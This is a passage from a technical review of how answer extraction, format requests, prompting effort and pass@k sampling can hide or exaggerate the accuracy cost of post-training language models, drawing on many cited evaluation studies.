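Evaluators often chain these methods. In *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), pattern matching first extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem, and an open-source checker called Math-Verify then compares it with the reference answer. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the extractor takes whatever follows "Answer:" and GPT-4.1 grades it.

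### The first token and the written answer

Choosing the most probable letter made sense for base models, which follow instructions too poorly for their free text to be easy to interpret. It works less well after instruction tuning. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions with an instruction to reply with a single letter. They compared the most probable first letter with the option that the written reply chose. These are five of the six:

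| Model | Replies where the two disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, found a larger difference for Gemma-7b-Instruct, which scored 50.8% by its written answers and 30.2% by first token. If first-token scoring measures the base model accurately, using it for both models would overstate any loss from alignment by about 6 points for the smallest Llama and 20 for Gemma.

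Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the letter came later. The follow-up therefore also read the answer from Gemma's third token and from Llama 2's second, because Llama 2 opens with a space. This helped slightly, but when the researchers added typos or reordered the options, the written answers still changed less than the answers read from these tokens.

Solved examples in the prompt can also distort the first token. On opinion-survey questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat a sample layout ending in "Answer: C". Judged by its first token, the model then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

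A model can also score lower on its written answers than on its first tokens. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but first-token scoring still records a choice when a model refuses. The problem shrinks as models get better at following the instruction to give one letter, so these figures from early models probably overstate it for newer models that reply directly. But a model that reasons in writing before it answers has no letter near the start, however well it follows instructions.

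### What patterns miss

Pattern matching works only when a model phrases its answer in an expected way. The official program for MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, looks for "answer is (X)" and then for "Answer: X". If both fail, according to *ABCD* (2026), it accepts any letter from A to J that stands alone. "I" is one of those letters, so the program can mistake the "I" in a closing "I hope this helps" for option I. *ABCD* instead searches for the full text of an option and guesses at random if it finds no answer, so a reply with no recognizable answer to a ten-option question has a one in ten chance of being marked correct.

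Scoring programs can also misread numbers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a program for scoring a multilingual version of GSM8K. The program takes the last number after a fixed phrase, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it reads the German "1.000", meaning a thousand, as 1. Taking the last number in a reply is also risky for base models, which may go on to write another problem with its own numbers.

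Using a language model to find the answer avoids some of these errors but introduces others. In *xFinder* (2024), GPT-4 extracted the answer correctly only 66% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of question. GPT-4 was an early model, but evaluators still have to check the model they use as a grader. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) checks both pattern matching and a model grader against 1,200 human judgments.

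### How much of a gain is format

Lyu measured how much the choice of extractor can change a comparison between two models. The study covers reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Developers often report that this training also raises scores on unrelated tests such as MMLU. Lyu generated replies from released base models and their RL successors, then scored the same text twice, once with an extractor copied from public code and once with a fixed extractor that Lyu wrote.

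The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, a letter that stands alone on a line, or one that follows a cue such as "the answer is" or "option". If it finds none of these, the question counts as wrong. The calculation is then:

reported gain = acc(RL, h) − acc(base, h)

fixed gain = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω)

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

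On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's measured accuracy by 30.6 points with an extractor that looks only in the box, but by 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 68%.

The main result pools 46 such comparisons, from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Lyu included a comparison only if the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's replies, with the two models' rates within 20 points of each other. The mean gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. The format share, which is the summed format gains divided by the summed reported gains, is 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

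RL had mostly changed where the models wrote their answers. Among the multiple-choice replies that the fixed extractor could read, 27% of those from base models and 58% of those from RL models contained a boxed answer. The base models gave nearly all their other answers in ordinary sentences.

Because Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, its rules could have produced the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the correct answer was, and a third settled their disagreements. By their reading, the format share was 77%. On the ARC-Challenge example, their readings suggest that even the 9.8-point gain is too large. In a sample of 80 questions, they found the base and aligned models both 90% accurate. The fixed extractor had missed many of the base model's correct answers, including some that read "boxed{B}" without the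 backslash.

Public extractors also give different results. On those same ARC-Challenge replies, two of them gave a gain of 30.6 points, one that also searches the text for letters gave a gain of 1.0, and one that requires a line reading "Answer: X" gave a loss of 1.8. Across all combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the median gap between the largest and smallest gains was 15 points, several times the size of most alignment taxes that researchers argue about.

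The 82% format share depends on the extractor and the prompt, so it doesn't estimate how much published gains are inflated. Nearly all of the pooled gain comes from extractors that look in the box first, and Lyu applied these to benchmarks for which the repositories they come from mostly don't use them. The share was 56% for the extractor that also looks for letters in the text. It was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't, and a differently worded pilot prompt gave 31% for one pair on MMLU. Published results can still have the same weakness, because developers read the answers out of generated text for at least 13 of the 17 comparable results in the releases Lyu surveyed.

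The effect nearly disappeared in one larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different RL recipe called DAPO. Its format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The base model boxed 99% of its answers when asked to, and the DAPO model boxed only 15% when not asked, so the training had changed little about where answers appeared. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% here would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters and below. A single pair is not enough to separate the effects of size, recipe and base model.

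### How the same error hides or invents a tax

Lyu measured gains, but the finding applies to losses too, because an observed gap is a reported gain with its sign reversed. If post-training teaches a model to write answers where the extractor looks, each point gained from format hides a point of lost capability. If the model learns to write them somewhere else, its score drops even though the answers are no worse.

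Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write a score as q × u, where q is the share of replies in which the extractor finds an answer and u is the accuracy of the answers it finds. Here are two hypothetical cases, assuming that the answers it misses are as accurate as the ones it finds:

| | Base model: correct × found | Aligned model: correct × found | Real loss | Observed gap |
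|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden loss | 80% × 70% = 56% | 74% × 95% = 70% | 6 points | −14 points |
| Invented loss | 80% × 95% = 76% | 80% × 70% = 56% | 0 points | 20 points |

Chang and colleagues' own experiments come close to both cases, although they start from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training is RL on mathematics. They trained some versions on GSM8K to give the final answer after four hash signs and others to put it in a box. They then tested the models on the harder MATH-500 and asked for the answer after hash signs. A strict extractor looked only there, while Math-Verify searched the whole reply. The figures are changes in points from the model before training:

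| Format rewarded in training | Strict extractor | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Hash signs, run 1 | −1.2 | −6.8 |
| Hash signs, run 2 | +11.0 | −11.0 |
| Hash signs, run 3 | +15.8 | −8.2 |
| Box, run 1 | −10.4 | +0.8 |

In the second and third runs, the strict extractor shows a large improvement, but Math-Verify shows a loss. In the last row, the strict extractor shows a loss of 10 points, and Math-Verify shows almost no change.

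Math-Verify can be wrong, because a program that searches the whole reply may give credit for a correct answer in the box even when the answer after the hash signs is wrong. In the first run, 67 of the 500 replies had this mismatch. One reply worked out an answer of −50, boxed it, and then wrote 50 after the hash signs. Another turned 6 + 9i into 69. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, and training on them seems to have left the model with a habit of writing bare digits after the hash signs.

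Chang and colleagues therefore had people decide which final answer each reply gave. Averaged over the three hash-sign runs, the strict extractor showed a gain of 8.5 points, while the human estimate was a loss of 7 to 10 points. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the human estimate was from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 6. These results support the conclusion that the strict extractor overstated the change, but they can't establish that the model got worse.

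The strict score is still useful because it reflects whether the model puts its answer where the prompt asks. Before training, 95% of the model's GSM8K replies had an answer after the hash signs when the prompt asked for one. Training on boxed answers cut that share by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs. For someone whose software reads only the text after the hash signs, the model now performs much worse, even if its arithmetic is as good as before.

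Even an extractor designed to be fair can show a false loss. In a pilot on 100 questions with a Llama-3.1-8B pair, the RL model scored 19 points below its base under Lyu's fixed extractor. The extractor found answers in 80 of the base model's replies but only 53 of the RL model's. Among the answers it found, the RL model's were slightly more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.8%. The box-only extractor showed no change because it couldn't read answers from either model's replies.

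### Does asking for a strict format lower accuracy?

Evaluators can make extraction reliable by requiring a format that software can parse, such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields. But this requirement can change the model's answers. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to use such formats, and that the decline was generally larger with stricter formats.

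Later work finds that the effect of asking for a specific format depends on the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models on mathematics, science and logic, asking for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six open-weight models scored lower on average than when they answered freely, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored slightly higher.

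Most of the loss came from asking the model for a specific format. Software can also force valid output by blocking every token that would break the format, but of the 39 combinations of model, test and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without such blocking. Part of the apparent loss came from misread answers. On MATH-500, even a symbolic checker kept missing correct answers in unfamiliar markup. When Lee and colleagues switched to a model grader there, the measured loss shrank.

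Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a strict format hurts when a task is already near the limit of what a model can do. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without JSON, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 89% to 52%. To test whether the longer instructions caused the drop, Fan wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same information without JSON. Haiku scored 81%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of its drop. Fan also reports a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

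Haiku 4.5 lost nothing with JSON in Lee and colleagues' mathematics test but lost 36 points in Fan's. The results seem contradictory, but the two tests made different demands. Fan's JSON prompt ran to 1,774 characters and required separate fields for the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to replies that hit the length limit before they finished. GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted with four times the space, so length can't be the whole explanation. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Tam and colleagues': a format request can greatly lower a model's score, particularly when the format is elaborate and the model has little room for its reply, but some models handle a simple format without loss.

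Fan's experiments and those of Lee and colleagues included no base models, so they don't show whether requesting the same format from both models would favor the base or the aligned model. The effect is easier to predict in the usual set-up. If the aligned model has to reply in JSON while the base model continues solved examples in plain text, any performance lost to the JSON format counts as alignment tax.

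A tester who needs structured output can let the model answer freely, then ask it to reformat the answer. Compared with asking for structured output directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 comparisons in Lee and colleagues' tests and worsened it in two.

### Scoring stored replies a second time

Testers can look for extraction errors without running the models again if they save every reply in full. They score the replies with the original extractor and with a second one that accepts other ways of stating an answer, then report the gap between the models' scores under each. They should also report how often each extractor found an answer for each model. An extractor that finds answers in 95% of one model's replies and 70% of the other's needs fixing before anyone interprets the gap in scores.

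*SEPAL* (2026), which describes a method for combining language models, gives a small example of the procedure. During development, the researchers found that their parser was too narrow to read replies such as "A: Yes" to yes-or-no questions. They corrected the parser, which all the methods shared, and re-scored every affected reply without selectively generating new ones.

A second extractor is a useful check only if it works differently from the first. The two extractors that agreed on a 30.6-point gain in Lyu's example both look for the last box, so their agreement doesn't confirm the gain. But a very lenient extractor can credit a correct number that the model mentioned and then abandoned. People therefore need to read a sample of replies, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include replies on which the extractors agree, because both can be wrong in the same way.

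Re-scoring also can't recover an answer that a model never wrote. In Lyu's pilot with the differently worded prompt, the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's replies and 24% of the RL model's. When it found one, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the 12-point gain that remained after re-scoring came from the RL model stating an answer more often. A tester would have to run the base model again with a better prompt to find out whether it could have answered the other questions.

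## Unequal effort in getting the best from each model

Post-training is partly elicitation that the developer has done in advance. Over many thousands of examples, the aligned model learns to recognise a question, write out its working, put the answer where people expect it and stop. A base model can often do all of this too, but only with a suitable prompt. A tester who writes one quick prompt for each model puts the same effort into both, but the aligned model also benefits from the developer's months of earlier work.

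Researchers widen the difference by mostly reading the outputs of the model they are presenting. They fix the prompts it handles badly, then reuse the final settings for the comparison model. RL also adapts the model's weights to the prompt. Training typically uses one template and one answer format throughout, and the base model is then tested in that same format without that training.

### Which way the error points

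Call a model's score under the strongest possible elicitation its ceiling, and the distance between the ceiling and the measured score its shortfall, u. The real loss is the base model's ceiling minus the aligned model's. Then:

observed gap = real loss − u_base + u_aligned

The tax looks smaller when the base model scores below what it can reach, and larger when the aligned model does. Suppose the base model could reach 80% and the aligned model 77%, a real loss of 3 points. With a poor prompt, the base model gets 65% and the aligned model 75%. The measured loss is then 3 − 15 + 2 = −10 points, so the aligned model appears to have gained 10 points.

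If both models fall short of their best possible scores by the same amount, the shortfalls cancel in the comparison, however large the shortfalls are. Equal effort helps only if it makes the shortfalls equal, but the same amount of work can leave one model much further from its best possible score than the other.

### An audit of seven reinforcement-learning papers

The best-documented cases of too little effort going into measuring the base model come from research on RL for mathematics. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers, several of which reported large gains from random rewards or from no external reward. They compared each paper's score for the model before RL with the developer's official figure or with a standardized evaluation. In most of the papers, the starting score was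 far too low. In quite a few, the reported gain was actually a loss, because the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured correctly.

The best-known of the seven is *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them useless. Their baseline on MATH-500 was 49.4%. The audit preferred 64.3%, a zero-shot score from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which Prabhu co-wrote. Replacing the baseline changes the gains like this:

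| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over the 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 16.4 | 1.5 |

In *Spurious Rewards*, a note on the paper, the research team at chip maker Graphcore makes the same correction in round numbers and concludes that part of the gain remains.

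The audit took its figures from publications and did not rerun the models. Its corrected column replaces the base model's score but keeps the trained model's, which assumes that the better settings would not have raised the trained model's score. If they would have, the correction removes too much of the reported improvement. The trained model probably had less to gain, because RL had already fitted it to the original format, but measuring the difference would require rerunning both models. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained weights and their models' answers to each question, which would make such checks possible.

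*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check on whether researchers under-report their trained models' scores too. It re-evaluated seven RL-trained models under one standard set-up. Across 14 comparisons, the published score was higher than the re-evaluated score in eight and lower in six, and the published scores averaged about 2 points higher. The largest difference was 15.8 points, for the small model Open-RS3 on a competition test. Most of these models were not in the audit, and some of the published scores used different metrics. Still, the results give no sign that researchers under-report their trained models by anywhere near the 15 points missing from the Qwen baseline.

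Chandak and colleagues attribute the low baselines to mundane causes: answer formats, weak answer extraction, missing solved examples, length limits and sampling temperature. They describe their diagnosis of each paper as a guess. Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of their audit, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists these diagnoses. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewarded a model for being sure of its answers, and its base model scored badly on GSM8K because it did not follow the required format. With the usual boxed format, the base model beat the trained one. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested its base model without examples and in a poor format, and the trained model never passed the base model's official few-shot score. For three other papers, Chandak and colleagues attribute the low baselines to a temperature at or near zero.

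Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with a base model's few-shot score is not entirely fair, but they argue that a method which improves reasoning should at least beat a few solved examples, which require no training. That is a reasonable test of a claim about reasoning, but it isn't enough to measure what training did to the weights, since the examples might help the trained model as well.

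### How the criticised researchers responded

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao and colleagues, reports that their findings hold across several prompts, but it also shows how easily a change of prompt improves the base model. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points, from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is almost exactly the audit's baseline. Using a block of meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised it by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, compared with 21.4 points from training on random rewards.

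The two sides disagree less than the audit's title suggests. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving the models' capability. They think the training amplifies the model's existing habit of working through problems in Python code that it never runs. The share of its answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Prompting the model to use Python has much the same effect.

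*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), another of the seven papers, now separates the two effects itself. It reports that RL on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, and the revised abstract adds that 8.6 points of this gain go beyond format correction. The other 29.0 points, or 77% of the gain, therefore came from format correction. On the average of six tests, the gain was 18.1 points, of which 7.0 went beyond format correction.

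These results don't settle why random rewards work. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, lists three competing explanations, including leaked test questions, and describes the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, training details and models. The baseline matters more than the explanation when measuring an alignment tax, because a base model score that is 15 points too low could hide a tax of up to 15 points.

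### What strong elicitation of a base model looks like

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) presents URIAL, an early attempt to get assistant-like behaviour from a base model by prompting alone. URIAL uses the same system prompt and three example exchanges for every question. The system prompt introduces a conversation with a helpful, honest assistant. In the example replies, the assistant greets the user, lists its points in detail and ends with a friendly summary. In one of them, it politely declines to give advice on torturing a friend.

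Lin and colleagues compared models on 1,000 instructions, scoring the replies for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their makers' tuned chat models. Several of these qualities concern style, which URIAL's examples demonstrate directly, so the result is better evidence about chat quality than about mathematics or knowledge. The tuned models also date from 2023, when post-training was much lighter than it is now.

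The paper gives a reason to expect that prompting can make a base model behave much like an aligned one. Lin and colleagues had an aligned Llama 2 model write a reply, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice matched the aligned model's token 77.7% of the time, and the aligned model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over words such as "However" and "Thank". But at each position the base model saw the aligned model's reply so far, so the test shows that a base model can continue a good answer, which is easier than starting one. A few different tokens can also determine the rest of the reply, as when a model begins with "sorry".

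*Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces BOSE, a benchmark evaluation method designed around how base models work. For open-ended questions, its prompt gives solved examples labeled "Problem:" and "Solution:", each ending in a boxed answer, and omits the usual instructions about being an expert. Generation stops if the model writes "Problem:" again, which prevents it from inventing and answering further questions. For multiple-choice questions, BOSE leaves the options out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer's text as a continuation of the question. This is closer to pretraining data, where sentences like "The capital of China is Beijing" are more common than a list of options followed by a bare letter.

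They also tested the parts of the open-ended prompt separately, on five mathematics benchmarks and one of logic. These are the average scores of three base models:

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no examples | 6.5 | 7.0 | 58.5 |
| Instructions and examples | 12.9 | 23.0 | 36.0 |
| Plain labels, no examples | 25.6 | 23.9 | 46.4 |
| Plain labels and examples (BOSE) | 49.2 | 52.5 | 60.5 |

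Llama's score rises by 43 points between the first row and the last. A researcher who gave this base model the prompt written for chat models would attribute most of that rise to post-training. Qwen gains only 2 points, and its score drops sharply with the two intermediate prompts, so extra work on a prompt can also hurt performance. On three of the six benchmarks, Qwen did better with plain instructions than with BOSE.

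Luan and colleagues judged their method partly by whether it ranked base models in the same order as the tuned models made from them. Across six Llama pairs, agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.78 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. This criterion is sensible for a developer choosing a base model to build on. It is less suited to measuring an alignment tax, because agreement between the base and tuned rankings counts as a sign of accuracy. If post-training harmed some models more than others, an accurate test would rank the base models differently from the tuned ones.

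### Soft prompts

A tester can also let an optimizer find the prompt. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. In soft-prompt tuning, the tester puts a few extra vectors in front of the question and adjusts them until the model produces the desired answers, while keeping the model's weights fixed. These vectors need not correspond to any words.

Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* to test base models fairly. They train ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples. Vectors in a 7-billion-parameter model commonly have 4,096 numbers each, which would mean training 40,960 numbers, or about 0.0006% of the model's total. Erkan says in a post for the German AI company Aleph Alpha that training takes about a minute and a half.

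To check that the vectors improved formatting without adding knowledge, the researchers tracked both. Format-following accuracy, the share of replies in the required format, rose to 90% to 100%, while knowledge accuracy, which counts a correct answer in any format, stayed flat. Across seven models and seven datasets, soft prompts outperformed zero-shot and few-shot prompts and left the smallest gap between base and post-trained models.

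Part of that advantage depends on strict scoring. The few-shot prompts had three examples, but many base models still scored near zero because their answers did not match the required format exactly. A more tolerant extractor would presumably have recovered some of those points without any tuning. The knowledge score on open-ended tasks is instead too lenient, because its model grader accepts a correct answer anywhere in the reply, even if the reply goes on to give a wrong one.

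Post-trained models benefited from soft prompts too, so a tester who tunes vectors for the base model but gives the aligned model an ordinary prompt would overstate the alignment tax. Soft prompts can also do more than fix formats. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, a LessWrong forum post, reports using a soft prompt trained on general text to reverse the chat fine-tuning of TinyLlama, a small open model. Soft prompts may therefore restore abilities that alignment has suppressed, which makes them useful for distinguishing suppression from real loss. However, they require access to the model's internals, and training them on the benchmark's own training questions is a mild form of fine-tuning both models before the test.

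### What "equal effort" could mean

Giving both models the same prompt isolates the effect of the weights, takes little work and is easy to reproduce. But like a shared format, a shared prompt can favor one of the models, even if the evaluator doesn't intend it to. The Python sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6.

A tester can instead give each model the same search budget, either the same number of candidate prompts or the same hours of work, and keep the best prompt for each. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) did this with automatic optimizers for five chat models. The optimizer generated new instructions and kept them only if they scored better on a validation set, a group of questions reserved for choosing the prompt. Over eight datasets, the model rankings before and after optimization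 had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.23, so about four in ten pairs of models changed order. The researchers ran each optimization once, so some of that reshuffling may be noise.

An equal budget is easy to state and for others to check. It does not guarantee equal benefit: some of the models' scores fell, and on MMLU one optimizer failed to produce any new prompt for one model. The budget also ignores the elicitation that post-training has already done. Here is a hypothetical search, showing the best score found so far:

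| Prompts tried | Base model | Aligned model | Base minus aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 70 | −18 |
| 10 | 66 | 72 | −6 |
| 50 | 74 | 73 | 1 |
| 200 | 76 | 73 | 3 |

Every row gives both models the same budget, but whether alignment appears to reduce or increase capability depends on where the tester stops. The type of search also matters, because an optimizer that only rewrites instructions will probably do little for a base model, which learns more from examples.

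**Testing each model to its own plateau** means searching until further prompts stop helping, even if the base model needs ten times as many. This comes closest to measuring the best each model can do, so it best fits a claim that alignment destroyed an ability. It also takes the most effort, and a plateau may only mean that one kind of search has stopped finding better prompts. Luan and colleagues' Llama model would have seemed stuck at 13% if a tester had tried examples only with the chat-style instructions. *Efficient Multiprompt Evaluation of LLMs*, which tried 100 prompt templates on 15 open models, offers a way to reduce the effort by estimating which prompt in a large pool is best.

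Trying more prompts also raises the best score by chance. Suppose 100 prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the tester tries each on a different set of 100 questions. The best will score about 81% by chance. If the base model needs the longer search, its score gets a larger boost, so the comparison shows a capability loss that alignment didn't cause. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

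A tester who can't continue the search until both models' scores level off can still publish the scores at each stage. If the aligned model's score has levelled off and the base model's is still rising, the real loss is probably at least as large as the observed gap.

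## Number of attempts, sampling and length limits

After finding the best prompt for each model, a tester has to decide how many times to ask each question, how much randomness to allow and how long an answer may be. Each choice can favour one of the models, and the number of attempts can reverse the result.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct, averaged over all questions. If each independent attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

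Suppose an aligned model always solves the same 60% of questions and never solves the rest, so it scores 60 for any number of attempts k. A base model that solves every question with probability 0.1 on each attempt scores 10 at k = 1, overtakes the aligned model at k = 9 and reaches about 88 at k = 20. Alignment therefore seems to add 50 points when the models get one attempt per question, but to lower the score by about 28 points when they get 20.

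Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is correct gives a noisy estimate. Testers therefore usually draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 20 answers are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced this estimator, warns against the obvious shortcut of putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here the shortcut gives 41.0%, and on average it comes out too low. Its error also depends on n, so it would treat two models differently if the tester sampled one of them more often.

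The estimator is unbiased only if the n answers are independent draws under the same settings.

### How post-training narrows a model's answers

Extra attempts help only if they differ from the first, and post-training tends to make a model's answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the open model Olmo 3 at each stage of post-training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, using the same sampling settings for every version, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason before answering kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version kept 34%. Versions trained with RL directly after pretraining kept 93%.

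Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, whose loss does not matter. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on IFEval, the instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

On GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, the base model got 56% right in one attempt and the reasoning version got 93%. With 16 attempts, every version reached 94% to 97%. The reasoning version's 37-point lead therefore almost disappears with 16 attempts, even though the sampling settings match.

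Other measures also show a loss of diversity. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than their base versions with all three prompting methods. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL on mathematics reduced the number of distinct strategies a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used per question from an average of 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies across 16 answers, while the trained model used the same strategy in all 16. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question, so RL had not only removed strategies.

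### Does pass@k show latent ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made large values of k central to the debate about RL. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on problems whose answers a program can check. Both models got the same prompt without examples, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

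They tested two other explanations. The first is that the trained model's answers are merely less random. Raising its temperature until its randomness matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it still scored below the base model. The second is that a model may reason badly and reach the right number by luck. To check this, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K questions that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a much harder school competition, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

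Those checks are necessary because luck can produce very high scores when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give a more extreme case, a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Their starting model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among the 30 answers would reach 98.7% after 128.

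As an alternative, they propose Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves every question half the time, and another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At τ = 0.2, Cover@τ is 100% for the first model and 50% for the second, while at τ = 0.8 it is 0% for the first and still 50% for the second. Pass@k for any k above 1 favours the first model and doesn't show that the second is more reliable on the questions it can solve.

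Dragoi and colleagues also prove how the two measures are related. If G(τ) is a model's Cover@τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1 every threshold counts equally. At k = 100, about 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 3%, which means that the score is almost entirely about whether a model ever succeeds.

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts by valid reasoning has some ability that a model with no successes lacks, and the hand checks suggest that many of the base models' rare successes come from valid reasoning. But those checks cover a few dozen questions, and they can't rule out luck on benchmarks with few possible answers. The problem is worst on multiple-choice tests, where at least one of 20 random guesses at a four-option question is correct 99.7% of the time.

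Newer work finds that the reversal is real but less general than Yue and colleagues suggested. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) retested four of the model pairs Yue and colleagues had used. The base model overtook the trained one in all four, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one pair passed, narrowly, a test of whether the sample supported both an early lead and a later deficit for the trained model. Yang then tested models on 1,060 competition problems they had not trained on, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed a reliable reversal. One of them, DeepScaleR, was 7.6 points ahead of its starting model at k = 1 and 2.0 points behind at k = 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss at any k up to 128.

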